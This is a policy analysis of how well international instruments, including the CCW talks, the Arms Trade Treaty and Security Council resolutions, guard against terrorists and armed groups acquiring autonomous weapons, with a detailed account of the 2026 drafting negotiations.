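The evidence that armed groups use drones is much stronger than the evidence that they use autonomous weapons. In July 2025, Secretary-General Guterres reported in *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* that both state and non-state actors used uncrewed systems, and that aerial ones were widespread in and outside conflicts. He also identified a trend towards improvising drones by modifying commercial models or making some of the parts, and towards converting drones into loitering munitions.

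Guterres described trends but gave no count of groups, drones or attacks, so his statements do not show how fast the danger is growing or what share of the improvised drones belongs to armed groups. They do suggest that armed groups can already use the third route for drones in general, and the safeguards cover that route worst.

A drone whose operator chooses the target is not an autonomous weapon, whether the operator pilots it remotely or it navigates to the target by itself. In his 2025 report, Guterres wrote that "some States" had tested or fielded swarming systems and uncrewed systems capable of autonomous navigation. Of non-state actors, he said only that military and security uses of AI were increasingly attractive to them. In *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2024), he had noted "growing concern" that they would acquire AI-enabled military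 systems. Neither report's account of AI and uncrewed systems includes a case of an armed group using a weapon that selected its own targets.

Armed groups that use remotely piloted drones could plausibly move to autonomous ones. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and according to the 2025 report, this is leading developers to build in more AI so that drones depend less on the link. Armed groups whose drones are jammed have the same incentive. Autonomy could also reduce the need for trained operators, and a lack of skill used to be one reason most non-state actors could not use advanced weapons. It doesn't follow that such groups can already make target selection work reliably, though a group that doesn't mind hitting the wrong people might not need it to be reliable.

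### Objections to the safeguards

The most practical objection is that civilian technology is too hard to control. In the 2024 report on science and technology, Guterres described AI as hard to monitor and regulate because it is intangible and changes fast, and noted that open-source models give more people access. Supporters of controls can reply that even a safeguard that doesn't stop everyone can raise costs, cause delays and deny a group the better components. Guterres noted in the same report that a small number of states carry out most AI research and development, so controls there could have wide effects. But this reply is weak for software that developers have already released, since nobody can recall every copy.

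Egypt objected on political grounds, writing in its reply to the United Nations that international initiatives on military AI must not impose "any type of discriminatory export controls" or arbitrary oversight. Egypt is concerned about terrorism, and submitted the draft of resolution 2370. Its objection applies less to the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires exporters to assess every sale in an objective and non-discriminatory way, and to resolution 1540, which puts the same duties on all states. It applies more to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose participants write lists that also affect buyers in countries with no vote on them.

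Argentina went further, although it also proposed stricter export rules. It wrote that measures should "neither limit nor deny" states' right to develop, acquire, transfer or use autonomous technologies. Read literally, this would rule out refusing a licence to any government, even one that regularly passes weapons to a militia. Argentina may have meant only that rich states should not use safety as an excuse to keep the technology for themselves. Licensing officials can respect that concern by judging each buyer and the risk of diversion instead of excluding whole groups of countries. They would still refuse some states, because a state is often the last lawful owner before a weapon reaches an armed group.

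Rules aimed at non-state actors could also leave state arsenals untouched, even though these are one of the main sources of weapons for armed groups. Bolton made a related argument against the proposed small-arms ban in 2001, when he called the distinction between governments and non-governments "irrelevant" to whether a user is responsible. Articles 6 and 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty partly address this objection because they also apply to government buyers. Secure storage also helps, but an army that buys thousands of autonomous munitions still creates a stock that could be lost or stolen.

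## Where do these safeguards stand in the negotiation of an instrument?

By November 2026, after three years of drafting, safeguards against terrorists and armed groups had only a weak place in the CCW talks. States had agreed in 2019 that they should consider the risk of terrorist groups acquiring autonomous weapons. On 3 September 2026, the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts removed the only draft paragraph that would have limited transfers, a day before the group adopted its final report. India and Russia proposed wording on theft and terrorists the same day. The Review Conference in November extended the talks to 2028, so states can raise the transfer limits and the proposed wording again, but any one state can block them.

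### What states agreed in 2019

In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the Group had drawn up. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire new weapons of this kind should consider physical security, other safeguards such as protection against hacking, and the risks of acquisition by terrorist groups and of proliferation.

This duty is weak. The principles are political, so a state that ignores them breaks no law, and nobody checks whether states follow them. A government only has to consider the risk, and it can do that without improving security. The duty applies when a state develops or buys a weapon, but not once the weapon is in storage. Principle (f) names terrorist groups but not criminals or other armed groups, although "proliferation" could include them.

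The Group's 2019 report contains a similar passage, which Russia read out in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, machine-made transcript. The passage lists proliferation and "acquisition by terrorist groups" among the risks that "should be considered, as appropriate". It covers design, testing and deployment as well as development, but "as appropriate" lets each government decide when the risk matters.

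### The rolling text and its paragraph on transfers

States had proposed their own drafts, including a draft Protocol VI in 2023 and a European working paper in 2024. From 2024 the Group worked instead on a rolling text by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, he described the text as a synthesis of states' proposals and positions.

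The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) does not mention terrorists, non-state actors, proliferation, diversion or theft. Its closest provision to a safeguard is a paragraph under which states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law.

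That paragraph did not specify a recipient, so it would have covered supply to a militia as well as to another government. But like the ICRC's 2024 proposal, it applied only to prohibited weapons, so a state could still have sold an armed group a loitering munition that reliably distinguishes a tank from a bus. The paragraph also let states keep, acquire or transfer small quantities for training and for developing countermeasures, without limiting who could receive them.

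A few other provisions would have helped incidentally. States were to ensure that people could deactivate the weapons in time, "and/or" that the weapons could destroy or disable themselves, which might make a captured weapon unusable. States also had to prevent and suppress violations of international law by persons under their jurisdiction. This duty would cover a militia member who attacked civilians with an autonomous drone, but perhaps not one who only possessed the drone. The duty to investigate and report incidents covered possible violations of the law of war, so the theft of a hundred munitions from a depot would not have triggered it.

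### The last week of drafting

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on the morning of Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left. He had removed the transfer paragraph, by then number 34. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he did so because some delegations could not accept "shall", which implied treaty language, and "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He added that the subject might become part of future negotiations.

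Nobody argued in that day's formal meetings that states should be free to transfer these weapons. The chair did not name the delegations that had objected to "shall", and they may have given further reasons in private. At least ten states regretted the loss of the paragraph: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. Germany said it still considered manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer an integral part of future negotiations. Ireland accepted the cut on the understanding that states could reintroduce the subject later.

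None of the ten mentioned terrorists or armed groups when they defended the paragraph. New Zealand and Sri Lanka had warned in 2024 that such groups could acquire autonomous weapons, but had not proposed a rule to prevent it. They now supported a rule that would have limited supply. Armenia was more specific, saying it would have welcomed text on the transfer of military technologies with autonomous capabilities and on the risk of their "possible diversion".

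Two proposals that afternoon dealt directly with acquisition, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia wanted to add the 2019 passage on proliferation and terrorist groups to paragraph 32, which covered weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It argued that states had already agreed to the wording and said it had heard no particular objections. South Korea thought the idea worth considering but wanted the passage to replace paragraph 47, which asked states to take the other rules into account at the design stage. Brazil, Pakistan, Austria and Mexico, however, wanted to keep paragraph 47.

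India proposed adding "prevent diversion, theft or illicit acquisition" to paragraph 44. This goes further than Russia's text because a state would have to act on the risk, not just consider it. It also covers any thief or buyer, not only terrorists. But it fits poorly in paragraph 44, where the measures are meant to promote responsibility and accountability among a state's own personnel. India also supported Russia's request to weaken the paragraph's opening from "should" to "are encouraged to", so states would only have been encouraged to prevent diversion, theft or illicit acquisition.

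India and Russia are unlikely advocates of such wording, because neither had backed a treaty. Many states that want a treaty were defending the transfer paragraph instead. One explanation is that a call to guard weapons against theft would barely restrict a military power, while a ban on making or transferring some of them could restrict its own forces and industry. But India said it had raised diversion before and had heard general support for the concern, so its proposal was not simply a late attempt to draw attention away from other subjects.

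In December, the duty to suppress violations covered international law in general. By 3 September, it covered only law applicable in armed conflict, and only the use of the weapons. South Korea suggested adding "their" before "use of LAWS", which, read literally, would have limited the duty to states' own use and excluded a militia's. Turkey wanted the duty to apply on a state's territory instead of under its jurisdiction, which could exclude a citizen who supplies an armed group from abroad.

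The draft also called for weapons to be "traceable". A speaker from Nottingham University proposed defining traceability as recording and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The term did not refer to police tracking down a stolen weapon, so this provision is not one of the safeguards. The United States and Israel wanted to delete the paragraph that contained it.

### What the Red Cross asked for in 2026

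The ICRC did not mention non-state actors in its annexed reply of 2024, but its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, argued that states and non-state armed groups could acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, as with other weapons. It also cited the risk that these weapons would spread beyond armed conflict, and their possible use "for criminal or terrorist purposes". It gave these as reasons to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, along with the danger to civilians and to soldiers who surrender.

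The clause the ICRC drafted is narrower than this argument. It would prohibit states from developing and using such weapons, but it does not mention transfer or stockpiling, which the ICRC's 2024 proposal covered. The ICRC also urged states to keep the draft's existing prohibitions, including the paragraph on transfers. After the chair removed that paragraph, the ICRC's clause alone would not have stopped a government from selling existing stocks to a militia.

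### The adopted report

On the evening of 4 September, in den Bosch suspended the formal meeting and asked delegates to finish and adopt the report in another room. They reached consensus that night, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirmed. The transcripts of the formal meetings do not show whether the Indian or the Russian wording survived. When in den Bosch presented the report the following week, he listed human control, risk mitigation and accountability among the agreed elements, but did not mention transfer, diversion or terrorists. This is only weak evidence that neither proposal was adopted, because he might have left a short line under risk mitigation out of a speech.

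None of the elements would bind states yet. According to the United Nations, Turkey said before the adoption that it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. It added that the report must not affect states' "legitimate research, development and industrial activities". Any future rule on transfers would have to address that concern, which resembles Argentina's and Egypt's objections to export controls.

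The content of the elements still matters, because treaty supporters want to build on them. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate from the Group's text. If that text has no transfer rule, states that want one will have to persuade others to add it late in the process. Before the March 2026 session, the chair was already urging delegations not to suggest new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which follows the talks for a women's peace organisation.

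### CCW or General Assembly?

The CCW is a treaty on armed conflict, which limits what it can do about non-state actors. In 2001 its parties amended Article 1 to extend the convention to internal conflicts. If such a conflict takes place in a state that has accepted the amendment, every side must apply the convention's prohibitions and restrictions, including armed groups that never signed it. The amended article excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A new protocol's rules on use would therefore cover a rebel army in a civil war, but generally not a drug gang that used an autonomous drone for a contract killing in peacetime.

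However, the amended article allows new protocols to set a different scope, and existing CCW protocols contain rules on transfers that apply in peacetime. Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, forbids parties to transfer these weapons "to any State or non-State entity". Amended Protocol II, on mines and booby traps, forbids them to transfer mines to anyone except a state or an authorised state agency. The Group's mandate required it to take the existing protocols into account, so a similar clause would have precedent in the convention. The convention is less suited to dealing with crime, policing and the trade in civilian parts.

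The General Assembly can discuss all of these subjects. In resolution 79/62 of December 2024, it called for informal consultations on autonomous weapons, which took place in New York in May 2025. That resolution and its successor mention non-state actors only in the preamble. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical considerations, but none specifically on proliferation or crime. Delegates could raise armed groups under security.

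Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote and open it for signature. It did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. However, states that vote against a treaty are unlikely to join it, and they could include major arms producers. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the UN transcript, Russia called it counterproductive to discuss autonomous weapons outside the CCW, and Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work. Britain's reason was that the CCW grounds the talks in the law of war, but that is also why the talks there give little attention to criminals and traffickers.

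### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group had recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria warned beforehand that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the outstanding issues.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces two accounts of it. According to the news service Swissinfo, nearly 100 countries had favoured negotiating a binding ban, but the United States and others opposed a specific mandate for this. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, was more positive, reporting that states would now start work on the text of an instrument to regulate "the use" of these weapons. Both accounts can be true,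 since states can draft an instrument before they decide whether it will be binding.

The need for consensus is probably a larger obstacle to safeguards against acquisition than the word "use" in the ministry's account. A delegation that dislikes transfer rules could argue that theft, storage and sale are outside the task because they happen before or apart from use. That argument would be fairly weak, since the phrase comes from a press release, the Group's earlier drafts dealt with manufacture and stockpiling, and Germany and Ireland reserved the right to return to the subject.

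### Where the safeguards could go

| Place | Model | What it could add | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | General Assembly resolutions since 2023 | A reason to read the other clauses strictly | Creates no duty |
| Ban on transferring prohibited weapons | CCW Protocol IV; the deleted paragraph | Cuts off supply of the weapons with no lawful use | Leaves out lawful autonomous weapons |
| Ban on transferring any autonomous weapon to non-state recipients | CCW Amended Protocol II | Covers sales and gifts to militias | Theft and home assembly |
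| Risk mitigation article | Guiding principle (f); India's proposal | Secure stocks and protection against hacking | Home assembly, and often weak verbs |
| Separate instrument | Resolution 1540; Arms Trade Treaty | Criminal law, licensing, parts and software | Needs its own negotiation |

States could most easily agree on a line in the preamble, but it would change the least. They are next most likely to agree on a risk mitigation article, because Russia and India have both proposed wording for one. Its value would depend on whether it obliges states to act. "States must prevent theft" would give other governments grounds to complain about an unguarded depot, while "states are encouraged to consider the risk" would add almost nothing to principle (f).

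The mine protocol offers the most useful model for transfers. A similar clause would stop a government from giving a militia even a precise and lawful loitering munition, which the paragraph deleted in September would have allowed. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have accepted the rule for mines, although the United States rejected a ban on supplying small arms to non-state actors in 2001. Mines may have been an easier case, because loitering munitions are probably more useful to rebel groups and therefore to governments that want to help them. Negotiators would also have to decide whether private arms companies and security firms may receive the weapons.

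A separate instrument could cover things a CCW protocol probably could not, such as a gang's workshop or a dealer in targeting software. The Security Council could act fastest, if no permanent member used its veto. A treaty negotiated through the General Assembly would avoid the veto, but it would take years and bind only the states that joined.
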